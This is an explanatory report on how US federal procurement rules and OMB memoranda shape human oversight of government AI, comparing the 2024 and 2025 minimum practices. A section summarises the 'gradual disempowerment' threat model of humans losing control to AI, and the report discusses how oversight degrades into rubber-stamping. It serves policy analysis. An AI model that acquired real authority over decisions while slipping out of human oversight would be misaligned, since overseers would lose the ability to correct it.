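# Government purchasing rules and human control of AI

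## How a purchasing rule can govern the use of AI

Procurement is how a public body buys goods and services, including the rules on what it may buy and on what terms. It affects artificial intelligence (AI) because governments buy much of the AI they use. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) cites a 2023 statement by US Senator Gary Peters that over half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors. Experts put the share higher in states and cities, which are less likely to employ people who can build such systems.

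A government that wants officials to keep control of decisions made with the help of software can pass laws about AI, or it can set conditions on what its own agencies buy. Some lawyers call the second approach regulation by contract. Purchasing conditions can also reduce human control, because a buyer can require a product with fewer human checks as easily as one with more.

### The stages of a purchase

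The American federal system is a convenient example because it has a separate document for nearly every stage. The first is a policy memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) calls these memoranda "intermediate instruments". They are more specific than a president's executive order but general enough to cover uses as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' suicide risk. OMB acts partly on authority from Congress, which told it to write guidance on AI in statutes of 2020 and 2022.

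The acquisition regulation comes next. It is the codified rulebook that contracting officers follow when they run a purchase and choose standard clauses. The federal one is the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR. Amending it normally takes formal rulemaking, with a published draft and a period for public comment. An agency can act sooner through a class deviation, an authorised departure from the regulation for a class of contracts.

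The agency then publishes a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid and lists what the agency wants. Bidders compete on the solicitation's terms, so a condition included there goes into every offer, whereas an agency that thinks of a condition after the award has to negotiate it with a company that already holds the contract. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies, when practicable, to disclose in the solicitation whether they expect to use the system for consequential decisions.

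Once the agency chooses a seller, the conditions become clauses in a contract, and a seller that breaks one faces the ordinary remedies of contract law. Often, though, instead of signing a new contract, an agency places an order under a standing one, such as those that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for the whole federal government. The terms of the standing contract govern each order, so whoever writes them sets the conditions for every agency that orders under it.

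The last opportunity is renewal. Federal contracts commonly give the government options to extend, and OMB applied its 2025 instructions to any option that an agency exercises more than 180 days after the instructions were issued, so older contracts come under the newer policy when they are extended. Long contracts delay this opportunity, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) found state AI contracts that run for a decade or more.

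Some AI is not covered at any of these points. OMB exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, and AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally in its own work. New AI features can also arrive in an update to software an agency already has, and OMB only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of them. For local governments, Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises the problem of AI proposals that bypass the conventional solicitation, where an official would have attached the conditions.

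### From a rule for the agency to a term for the seller

It is easy to confuse a memorandum, which binds officials, with a contract clause, which binds a company, because the two often cover the same subject in nearly the same words.

Suppose an agency pays disability benefits and wants software that ranks claims by how likely each claimant is to qualify, so that staff can take the strongest claims first. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effect, and presumes that AI used this way to decide benefit claims is high-impact. For high-impact uses, an agency must have safeguards called minimum practices in place, or else stop using the system or obtain a waiver. These practices include testing before deployment, training for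 the staff who operate the system, human oversight suited to the use and, when appropriate, human review for people who receive an unfavorable decision.

None of this obliges the software company to do anything. The agency can instruct its caseworkers to read low-ranked claims with care, but the program has to be built to display the facts that pushed a claim down the list, log when a caseworker moves one up, and let a supervisor switch the ranking off and go back to order of arrival. The agency will get these features reliably only if the contract requires them. OMB says contracts "must ensure compliance" with the minimum practices. Vendors must also give the agency the access and time it needs for independent evaluation, and the agency should keep its test data out of the vendor's reach.

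OMB leaves the contract wording open. A contracting officer who copies "suitable human oversight" into the contract has probably bound the seller to very little, since the phrase describes a duty of the agency and no particular feature of the software. If the officer instead specifies a display of reasons, an override, a log and an off switch, the seller must provide features that an engineer can build and a tester can check. Without such a clause, the agency may violate the memorandum even though the seller fulfills its contract. A contract can also secure a well-designed override for an office where no rule requires anyone to use it.

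### Delegation and the three human roles

The benefits agency might reply that its program decides nothing, because it only sorts a queue and a caseworker signs every award and refusal. Whether that is right depends on what counts as delegation.

Delegation means handing a decision, or effective power over it, to an AI system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a deliberate act in which someone allocates a task and transfers authority and accountability with it. But much power shifts without any such act. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction the economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that draws up the options can acquire real authority while managers keep the right to sign. For example, if a system ranks the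 500 claims that arrive each week and caseworkers have time for only 300, the ranking postpones the other 200, perhaps indefinitely, without anyone signing a decision on them.

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop an AI system's output or action. The term covers at least three jobs, and if a rule doesn't specify one, whoever installs the system will choose.

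A caseworker may decide the claim by reading the file, forming a view and issuing the result, with the software as one source of information among several. Alternatively, the system may produce the result, which the caseworker reviews and can change. Or a person may only be able to stop the system. For example, a manager who watches weekly error rates may be able to shut the program down but not to correct the result of any one applicant's claim.

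Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish human roles mainly by their causal place in the process. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce any output without their contribution, and "on the loop" if they stand outside the default process and can intervene in it. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the outside position, and only for a person who is prepared and placed to catch errors. Common usage is broader. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), for instance, counts as oversight any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The broad sense fits purchasing rules better, because officials use the word for all three jobs, but the narrow sense is a useful test. Under the narrow sense, an employee who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgment is in the loop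 but does not provide oversight.

Each job can also fail in its own way. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision is the strongest and slowest form of control, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring for exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades. Supervising aggregate results works at any volume, but supervisors notice harm to individuals late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) highlights another distinction in Baum and Laux's scheme, between an overseer who forms a judgment independently and one whose judgment the system has partly shaped. A caseworker who reads only the software's summary of a file is the second kind of overseer, whatever the contract calls the job.

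### Why gradual delegation produces no shock

An office can hand its decisions over to software over several years without anyone proposing it. Staff first make the decisions themselves, then review the software's decisions because it is usually right, and then review only a sample because the backlog has grown. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could gradually lose influence over whole societies in much the same way.

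They argue that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting and buying, and partly because these systems have needed people to run them. Officials can apply laws with discretion, for example, and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken. Institutions following their local incentives are enough to cause this, without any single advance in AI or any AI system that schemes. An agency has reason to automate because doing so clears its backlog and reduces its spending. Elections and oversight boards may continue while losing influence over what the state does.

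Legislatures tend to act on matters the public has noticed, usually because of a scandal or crisis. Gradual delegation to AI causes few of either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single agent or defining event, although a critical event may come at the end, after resilience has weakened. Faulty systems do cause scandals, but those scandals are about the faults, and delegation advances fastest through systems that work. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process may subvert the usual means of correcting course and cause harms that are hard to recognise in advance.

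All this is a forecast based on incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The more modest claim, that small transfers of authority attract little notice, does not depend on the predicted catastrophe.

Purchasing rules can govern the use of AI because a government that hands decisions to software usually has to buy it, even when the handover gets no public attention. Mulligan (2021) observed in *Procurement as Policy* that the machine-learning systems governments buy often displace discretion that policymakers or front-line staff used to exercise. One case in her work with Kenneth Bamberger concerns criminal sentencing software. How to account for a defendant's gender was a policy question, but the evidence suggested that the state had left it to the vendor, according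 to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*. Whoever approved the purchase could have asked how the software handled gender.

It is unclear how much requiring human oversight would achieve. Kulveit and colleagues include mandates for it among their remedies but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. A purchasing rule somewhat weakens the seller's incentive, because the government pays for the oversight features, but it does not reduce the agency's own wish to clear the backlog.

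### The case for a quiet lever, and Culpepper's warning

Purchasing rules can work without a shock, which is an advantage if none is coming. They can also be changed quickly. In May 2025, OMB began an overhaul of the entire FAR. According to the National Law Review, the council in charge of the regulation posted model deviations on a website, outside the official Federal Register, and agencies had 30 days to put each into effect. Formal proposals followed in June 2026. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, counted four of a planned twelve that month. OMB (2026) presented them as the start of writing into the regulation what agencies had already begun to do under temporary deviations.

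A government can also adopt a purchasing rule without winning a new vote in the legislature. The Federation of American Scientists recommends contract language to American states partly because it meets little political resistance and requires no new AI law. The people who read contracts are contracting officers, agency lawyers and bid managers, who are more likely to argue about a testing procedure than about whether AI is good or bad. A demanding clause may therefore survive where a bill with the same content would have become a partisan cause. But the next administration can change the rule just as easily. OMB replaced its 2024 memorandum on AI after about a year.

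The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules of corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and concluded that organised managers get to make the rules where the public pays little attention. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. This power comes mainly from companies' expertise, which governments lack, rather than from campaign donations. Legislators defer to that expertise, and the details go to committees of experts. Culpepper (2021) notes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that many of these experts manage firms or owe their seats to them.

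Purchasing terms for AI fit this description well. They are technical, few voters have heard of them, and the sellers understand the product better than the buyer does. On Culpepper's account, a careful official can insert a duty of human review because few people are watching, but an organised industry can remove it for the same reason and has more people to do the work. The Federation of American Scientists examined thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. Inertia would explain those figures as well as lobbying would, but in either case low visibility had not produced demanding terms.

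The warning has limits. Culpepper's cases concern governments that regulate firms, but a government that buys from firms can also refuse to buy, a power the managers in his cases did not face. Dominant trade unions in Denmark have also used quiet bargaining, so it does not serve only business. Companies may also disagree among themselves, as an AI developer and a firm that sells auditing services probably would. A quiet issue can also gain public attention. Morgan and Ibsen describe salience as something people construct, and cite a Swiss initiative on executive pay that won 67.9% of the vote in 2013 despite business opposition. Technical subjects gain that attention less often, though, and Culpepper's remedy is press coverage, which gradual delegation rarely attracts.

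### Four routes to private markets

A purchasing rule applies only to what the government buys, but it can also change private buying or selling. This effect is called spillover, and it can happen in four ways. The evidence on whether it happens in practice comes from earlier purchasing rules.

The simplest way for a government purchasing rule to affect other customers is for the seller to make one version of the product for everyone. If a separate government edition costs more to maintain than it saves, the seller of the ranking software will give every customer, including private insurers, the log and the override. The rule won't have this effect if the seller can turn those features off for other customers.

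Flow-down requires the main contractor to impose a contract term on its subcontractors. This extends the term to companies that never deal with the government, such as the developer of a language model inside the ranking software. The term formally covers only their work under that contract, but spillover occurs when they change their general practice to comply.

Other buyers may copy a government's terms. A hospital group without its own AI lawyers can use a clause that a government has already drafted and tested. Public bodies do this formally through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this also locks many jurisdictions into the same terms, good or bad.

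The fourth route is to increase the supply of auditors and standards. A rule that requires outside evaluation creates paid work for evaluators and a reason to agree on methods, and private customers can then hire the same firms. Whether this happens depends largely on how the rule is written. OMB requires an independent review of each impact assessment for high-impact AI, but the reviewer comes from within the agency, so that requirement alone creates no market for outside evaluators.

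All four routes can lead to weaker terms as well as stronger ones. A government that buys a product with fewer restrictions may end up changing the version everyone else gets.

### Three questions for any purchasing rule

The first questions to ask about a purchasing rule are whether it requires a person to make decisions, review them, or only be able to stop the system, and whether that person will have the time and information to do the job.

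A rule's effect also depends on whether it is binding in practice. A strict requirement in a memorandum may not appear in any contract. Even if it does, an official may be able to waive it, or nobody may check compliance. Useful evidence includes signed terms, published waivers, and cases in which an agency stopped using a system or a seller paid for a breach.

The final question is whether a rule's effects spread, since a rule can change one agency's benefits office without changing a nearby insurer. Copied wording is weak evidence of spread, because a buyer can copy a clause and never enforce it. It is much stronger evidence if a seller changes its product for customers who did not ask for the change.

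## The White House memoranda on federal use of AI

The main federal rules on AI have come in two pairs of memoranda, each with one on using AI and one on buying it. The Biden administration's pair was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, and *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18. On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced them with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing. The use memoranda contain the minimum practices, including those on human oversight. The purchasing memoranda are partly meant to get sellers to supply what agencies need to carry out those practices.

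### Legal authority and public comment

Congress ordered OMB to write guidance on AI but did not set the minimum practices itself. The AI in Government Act of 2020 told OMB to send every agency head a memorandum on the use of AI, after taking public input. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated the instruction and told OMB to draw on the nine principles in President Trump's executive order of December 2020. It also required a way to align AI contracts with the guidance. As Friedler and Selbst recount, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directly instructed OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and gave OMB 60 days to revise both memoranda.

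OMB published a draft of the first use memorandum in November 2023 and took comments for about a month. It responded to the 208 written submissions in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which groups them by topic without naming the commenters, so readers cannot tell which requests came from companies and which from advocacy groups.

One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI that breaks the rules. In reply, OMB cited the two statutes and its older authority to set binding policy on government information technology. The passage it quotes from the 2022 act concerns "appropriate use and protection of privacy and Government data and other information", which is an indirect basis for switching off, for example, an inaccurate medical model. But OMB's claim to authority did not depend on the executive order,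 which the next president could revoke.

Comments on the draft led OMB to loosen some requirements and tighten others. OMB moved the deadline for the minimum practices from August 1 to December 1, 2024, and spelled out when agencies need not let people opt out of AI, such as in fraud detection. It also answered complaints about the discretion of agencies' chief AI officers by requiring them to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. It refused to ban any use outright, although commenters had proposed bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition, or to commit to cutting the budgets of agencies that failed to comply.

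### Which uses the practices cover

OMB's 2024 memorandum defined two overlapping categories of consequential AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. In 2025 OMB merged the two into a single category, high-impact AI, which covers much the same interests except the environment.

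Whether a use of AI is high-impact depends largely on whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision, a phrase the 2025 memorandum does not define. OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot escape the practices just by having an employee sign the result. But OMB also notes that AI can contribute to a sensitive decision without its output being a principal basis for it, and the agency judges which is the case.

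In a footnote to the 2025 purchasing memorandum, OMB restates the definition as "the primary basis", which would cover only the most important input to a decision. The use memorandum's wording, "a principal basis", is broader because a decision can have several. OMB says it is taking the definition from the use memorandum, so the broader wording should prevail. But a contracting officer who reads only the purchasing memorandum might still classify too few systems as high-impact.

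Both memoranda on AI use also list purposes for which AI is presumed to be consequential. The 2024 list had 14 entries for safety and 14 for rights, with some overlap, and the 2025 list has 15. Both cover medical devices, risk assessments in law enforcement, immigration decisions, federal employment and eligibility for benefits. The 2025 list omits elections and voting infrastructure, student monitoring and discipline, emotion detection, tenant screening and child protection, which were on the 2024 list. An unlisted use can still qualify under the general definition.

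Friedler and Selbst consider the coverage largely consistent between the two versions, but the presumption became much weaker. In 2024 it applied to any listed use in which AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. In 2025 it applies only where AI already serves as a principal basis for the decision, which is most of what the agency would have to establish under the general definition anyway. The new presumption therefore excludes a tool that shapes a benefits decision without being a principal basis for it, which the old one would have covered.

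The presumption is also easier to rebut. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could do so, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it.

### Exclusions, waivers and the duty to stop

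Neither use memorandum covers AI that is a component of a national security system, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. The Defense Department is not generally exempt, so its AI outside national security systems must meet those practices, but it does not have to list its uses publicly one by one. In 2024 OMB required the department to release yearly totals, including how many uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied. The 2025 memorandum does not require this.

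Commenters had warned that agencies could stretch the national security exclusion to cover law enforcement and immigration systems. OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify for the exclusion, and that President Biden's order had left those systems to a separate national security memorandum.

The 2025 memorandum adds an exemption for pilot programs. A pilot need not meet the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so a trial on a small share of claims in a large benefits program could affect thousands of people.

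The waiver is almost the same in both versions. A chief AI officer may excuse a particular system from one or more practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. An agency with a large backlog might well claim that human review is such an impediment. The officer must decide personally, report to OMB within 30 days, recertify the waiver each year and publish a summary. These requirements constrain the officer, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

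The strictest rule in either memorandum requires agencies to stop using AI that does not meet the practices. The new administration kept this rule but moved the deadline. Agencies originally had until December 1, 2024, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year. The 2025 memorandum set a new deadline of April 3, 2026, 365 days after its own date.

Neither version of the memorandum sets a penalty for an agency that keeps using a non-compliant system. OMB can ask for reports and conduct reviews. It states that the 2025 memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person who loses a benefit because of a non-compliant system would have to sue under some other law.

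### The minimum practices compared

The table compares the practices in OMB's 2024 memorandum with those in its 2025 replacement. Some of the 2024 practices applied only to rights-impacting AI, while every 2025 practice applies to all high-impact AI.

| Practice | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in conditions close to real use. Do not use the AI unless the results show its benefits and adequate control of its risks. | Test, and plan how to reduce risks, with expected real-world outcomes in mind. | Weakened: no explicit bar after poor results |
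| Impact assessment | Cover purpose, benefits, risks and data. Show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives. | Cover purpose, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and benefits compared with existing processes. An official signs to accept the risk. | Kept, with a lower standard of justification and a new signature |
| Independent review | Someone outside the development team checks that the system works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. | Someone outside the development team identifies concerns or gaps for the official who accepts the risk. | Weakened |
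| Monitoring | Monitor continuously, with human review and new tests at least once a year. | Monitor continuously, with periodic human review where feasible. | Weakened: no minimum frequency |
| Staff training | Train operators regularly on the specific system, including on automation bias. | Train operators regularly on the specific system. | Kept, without automation bias |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that the AI may not make without additional human oversight. | Ensure oversight suitable for the use. | Weakened: no list of decisions |
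| Appeal | Offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable (rights-impacting AI only). | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. | Kept, for a wider range of AI |
| Public feedback | Consult affected communities and ask for public feedback (rights-impacting AI only). | Give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate. | Weakened |
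| Notice | Publish a plain-language description. Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them (rights-impacting AI only). | No such practice. | Dropped |
| Opt-out | Let people choose a human alternative, where practicable (rights-impacting AI only). | No such practice, except in pilots when possible. | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups. Stop if the agency cannot reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination (rights-impacting AI only). | Address unlawful discrimination within the impact assessment and monitoring. | Dropped as a separate practice |

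The headings changed less between the 2024 and 2025 memoranda than the requirements under them. Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies were not supposed to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, and an independent reviewer had to check this. Under the 2025 memorandum, the reviewer only comments, and another official decides whether to accept the risk. That official must sign the assessment, which is an improvement because investigators can later identify who accepted the risk. OMB still tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI when they cannot properly reduce its risks, but it no longer requires them to show that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

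The change to the training practice is small but relevant to human control. OMB's 2024 memorandum required training to combat automation bias, which it defined as people's tendency to favor a system's suggestions too much and overlook contrary information. The 2025 wording requires staff to learn to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. A good trainer would still cover automation bias, but an agency can now meet the requirement with a course on how to operate the software.

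Dropping the notice requirement also weakens the right to appeal. Under the 2025 memorandum, applicants can still ask for a human to review a decision, but they may not know that software made it. Someone who loses a benefit usually gets a letter explaining how to appeal, often because another law requires it. But if the letter does not mention the software, the applicant may contest the facts without knowing to ask how the system used them. The 2024 notice would have disclosed that software was used.

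It isn't always clear why the text changed. Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in the 2024 version and 9,700 in the replacement, and say some cuts may only remove repetition. They think the removal of notice and opt-out was deliberate, as part of a shift from protecting individuals to managing risk in general. They also think the cuts on discrimination were mostly intentional, because the words "equity" and "bias" are gone and the remaining text covers only discrimination that is already illegal. Both readings seem right, and the document could have been shortened without deleting an individual's right to choose a human.

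### What the oversight wording demands

The 2024 oversight practice required an agency to identify which decisions in its consequential uses of AI the AI could not make "without additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". For those decisions, a person had to be involved before the AI acted, or at least be able to intervene as it acted. The closest match is a caseworker who reviews a result and can change it. But the agency chose which decisions to list, and the wording allowed a very short list.

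In 2025 OMB instead told agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". This requirement covers every high-impact use, so no agency can avoid it by leaving a decision off a list. But "suitable" can be read in several ways. A caseworker who decides each claim would satisfy the requirement, and so would one who reviews the software's decisions. An agency could also argue that a manager who watches error rates and can shut the system down provides suitable oversight for a high-volume program. OMB does not say which of these it wants, how much time the person should have per case, or whether the person must see anything beyond the software's summary.

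The rule on fail-safes, which are mechanisms that limit the damage when something goes wrong, also changed. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to have one whenever immediate human intervention was not practicable. The 2025 memorandum requires one only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency could now find that neither human intervention nor a fail-safe is practicable and still go ahead, provided that it considers its oversight suitable overall. OMB gives a sensible example of a system that cannot wait for human approval, an automatic safety device that must act at once to prevent harm. Even then, the agency must work out some other form of oversight.

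The appeal practice is more specific about the human role. It calls for timely human review of a decision that has already gone against someone, but only if that person asks for it. Software can still make every initial decision, and the practice doesn't correct errors in an applicant's favor, which nobody is likely to appeal.

### A suicide-risk score as a worked example

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a model called REACH VET to predict which veterans are at risk of suicide. Its prevention program asks clinicians to review the patients the model identifies, and gives them only general guidelines so that they must use their own judgment. Friedler and Selbst reproduce what VA reported in 2024 about the model's risks, which is detailed enough to trace how the rules apply to the system.

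Neither memorandum exempts models for being simple. Friedler and Selbst point out that another VA score, which sorts patients by their care needs, counts as AI even though it uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

Whether REACH VET is a principal basis for a decision depends on the decision. When the clinician decides on treatment, the score is one consideration among many. But the score is probably the main basis for deciding which patients the program brings to the clinician's attention. Since this selection can affect whether a suicidal patient gets help, the use should count as high-impact. An official who looked only at the treatment decision could reach the opposite conclusion. That would have been harder in 2024, when the list named both suicide-risk assessments and "flagging patients for interventions", and significant influence on a decision was enough. The 2025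 list mentions only patient risk assessment in general.

If the use is high-impact, VA must test the model by comparing its predictions with what later happened to patients. VA warns that county coroners may have recorded the wrong cause for some deaths. The impact assessment must set out the expected benefit, which is not obvious because VA concedes that the program could take up clinicians' time that would do more good elsewhere. The 2025 rules require only a comparison with VA's existing process, while the 2024 rules would also have required VA to show that a model suits this task better than the alternatives, which might include asking more patients directly about suicidal thoughts. An independent reviewer then comments on the assessment, and an official signs it.

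Monitoring matters here because VA reported that the model's performance was getting worse over time and that VA was preparing an update. The 2024 memorandum required new tests at least yearly, while the 2025 one leaves the interval to VA. The 2025 training practice no longer mentions over-reliance by name, but the first risk VA lists is that clinicians will rely too much on the score. VA responds by showing them which risk factors led the model to identify a patient.

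The human oversight mainly helps patients whom the model identifies, because a clinician reviews each of them. When the model misses a patient, no clinician reviews the case, and nobody signs a decision to forgo the review. VA could have clinicians check a sample of the unidentified patients, but neither memorandum specifically requires this. Monitoring might eventually show that the model misses too many people, which would help later patients but not those already missed.

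Appeals would not help much either, because patients the model identifies get extra attention and those it misses receive no decision to appeal. The 2024 memorandum would have required VA to consult veterans about the system, describe it publicly in plain language and, where practicable, let them choose a human alternative. Of these requirements, the 2025 version keeps only a way to submit feedback, where appropriate. For this kind of system, the public description and the consultation are probably the bigger losses, since they could have led veterans' groups to ask about missed patients.

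### The paired purchasing memoranda

The 2024 use memorandum only made recommendations about contracts. Six months later, OMB's purchasing memorandum made many of them mandatory for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Contracts had to give the agency the information it needed to monitor the system and carry out the minimum practices. They also had to give it enough access and time to test the system in realistic conditions or, where practicable, test results detailed enough for others to verify. A vendor could not use the contract to stop an agency from disclosing how it tested the product or what it found. As far as practicable, vendors had to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or on another timely schedule based on their severity.

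Some contract terms directly supported human review. If an agency needed information from a vendor to notify people of decisions or handle their appeals, the contract had to require the vendor to provide it. An official who hears an appeal cannot assess an AI system's score without knowing what went into it, and often only the vendor can provide that information.

OMB's 2025 purchasing memorandum keeps the central requirement that contracts ensure compliance with the minimum practices, and it still bars vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's consent. It puts more emphasis on competition, on avoiding dependence on one vendor, and on buying American AI. But the minimum practices no longer require agencies to notify people or offer an opt-out, so contracts no longer have to make vendors support either. The memorandum also includes only a request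 that agencies consider requiring notice of new AI features, whereas the 2024 version stated that they should require it.

The two memoranda also treat existing contracts differently. The 2024 memorandum gave agencies until November 1 of that year to find all their contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI and until December 1 to bring them into compliance. For other AI, the rules applied to solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum 11 days later.

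The 2025 version has no similar order to revise existing contracts. It applies to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to contract extensions after that date. It rescinded the earlier memorandum immediately, so for about six months neither applied to new solicitations. The minimum practices still covered AI that agencies bought during or before that period, so an agency could have a duty to test a system without a contractual right to the vendor's help. The 2024 use memorandum had already suggested asking vendors to cooperate voluntarily in such cases.

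Both purchasing memoranda make an exception for common commercial products with embedded AI, which comes from the definition in the 2022 act. Agencies must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI, so a word processor that an agency buys mainly for its AI probably does not qualify.

The exception makes sense for spelling correction but is harder to apply to office software with a general AI assistant. Suppose a caseworker uses the assistant to summarise medical evidence and then decides claims largely from the summaries. The use memorandum can apply here because it covers AI functions regardless of how the agency acquired them. But if the agency bought the software as an ordinary office product, the purchasing memorandum did not require the agency to negotiate for testing access or a record of what the assistant left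 out.

### Whether the memoranda last

Friedler was an assistant director in the White House science office under President Biden, where she helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and contributed to the 2024 use memorandum. She and Selbst disclose this in their article, which argues that her former colleagues' work has had a lasting effect. Her role is a reason to read the article with some caution, although the texts support much of what she and Selbst say.

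Federal agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, and OMB has one technical office to oversee them. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB cannot write rules for each use, so it needs intermediate instruments, with steps that any agency can take and OMB can check without expertise in medicine or policing. They think this need explains why a new administration with very different views kept the chief AI officers, the public inventories, the minimum practices and the duty to stop. They also credit the 2020 executive order, which both presidents left in place, and some continuity in staff. Writing the first memorandum and taking comments on it had also been a lot of work, which the new administration would not have wanted to repeat.

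The administration described the change differently. According to the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, a summary of the White House announcement, the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" from those of the previous administration. New administrations can be expected to make such claims, and Friedler and Selbst have better evidence about the structure of the rules. But the new policies did remove many of the protections that a member of the public would notice.

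They were also easy to replace. The first use memorandum took almost five months from published draft to final text. The second appeared 70 days after the president asked for it, and Congress did not have to vote. By then the original minimum practices had been binding for only four months. Some memorandum will probably always exist, because an intermediate instrument is needed and the 2020 act requires one, but that need does little to protect any particular practice. A future OMB could keep every heading in the 2025 version but define "suitable" oversight as a yearly report.

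One change of administration is also limited evidence. The features that survived help the White House manage its agencies, which any president will want to do. Notice and opt-out mainly help individuals, and they burden agencies, which gives a president who wants faster adoption a reason to drop them. Human oversight falls between the two. It protects the public but also protects agencies from embarrassing errors, which may be why the requirement survived in vaguer form.

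A contract can outlast the memorandum that prompted it. If an agency had already signed a contract requiring an override and a log of changes, the vendor would still have to provide both after April 2025, until the contract ended or the parties amended it. Agencies had little time to sign such contracts under the 2024 purchasing rules, which applied to consequential AI for four months and to other AI for 11 days.

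## How federal agencies applied the memoranda

Most of the public evidence on how agencies apply the memoranda comes from the lists of AI uses that Congress requires them to publish each year. The 2025 lists contain 3,611 uses. Agencies marked 445 of these as high-impact, but few of those entries showed completed safeguards. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the systems. Some finished the work, while others reclassified systems, moved them back to an exempt stage or missed the deadline.

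### The 2025 inventory

OMB combines the agencies' lists of AI uses into one public inventory. Forty-one agencies contributed to it and reported 69% more uses than in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, but that figure is based on an early count of 1,757 for 2024. The final 2024 count was 2,133, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*.

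Some of the growth in disclosed AI use comes from fuller reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's total rose from 18 uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to research projects that NASA had not listed before.

Agencies listed 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in 2024 and 445 high-impact ones in 2025, but their share of all reported uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 215 of the 445, the Justice Department for 114 and the Department of Homeland Security for 55. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported the most uses overall, 447, but marked only two as high-impact. VA runs hospitals, which explains part of the difference between its high-impact count and that of HHS, but probably not all of it.

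Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies reported whether contractors were involved, so the terms of their contracts matter. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that companies sometimes introduced AI when an agency had set no requirement for it, so the agency had no AI solicitation to which it could attach conditions (GAO, 2026).

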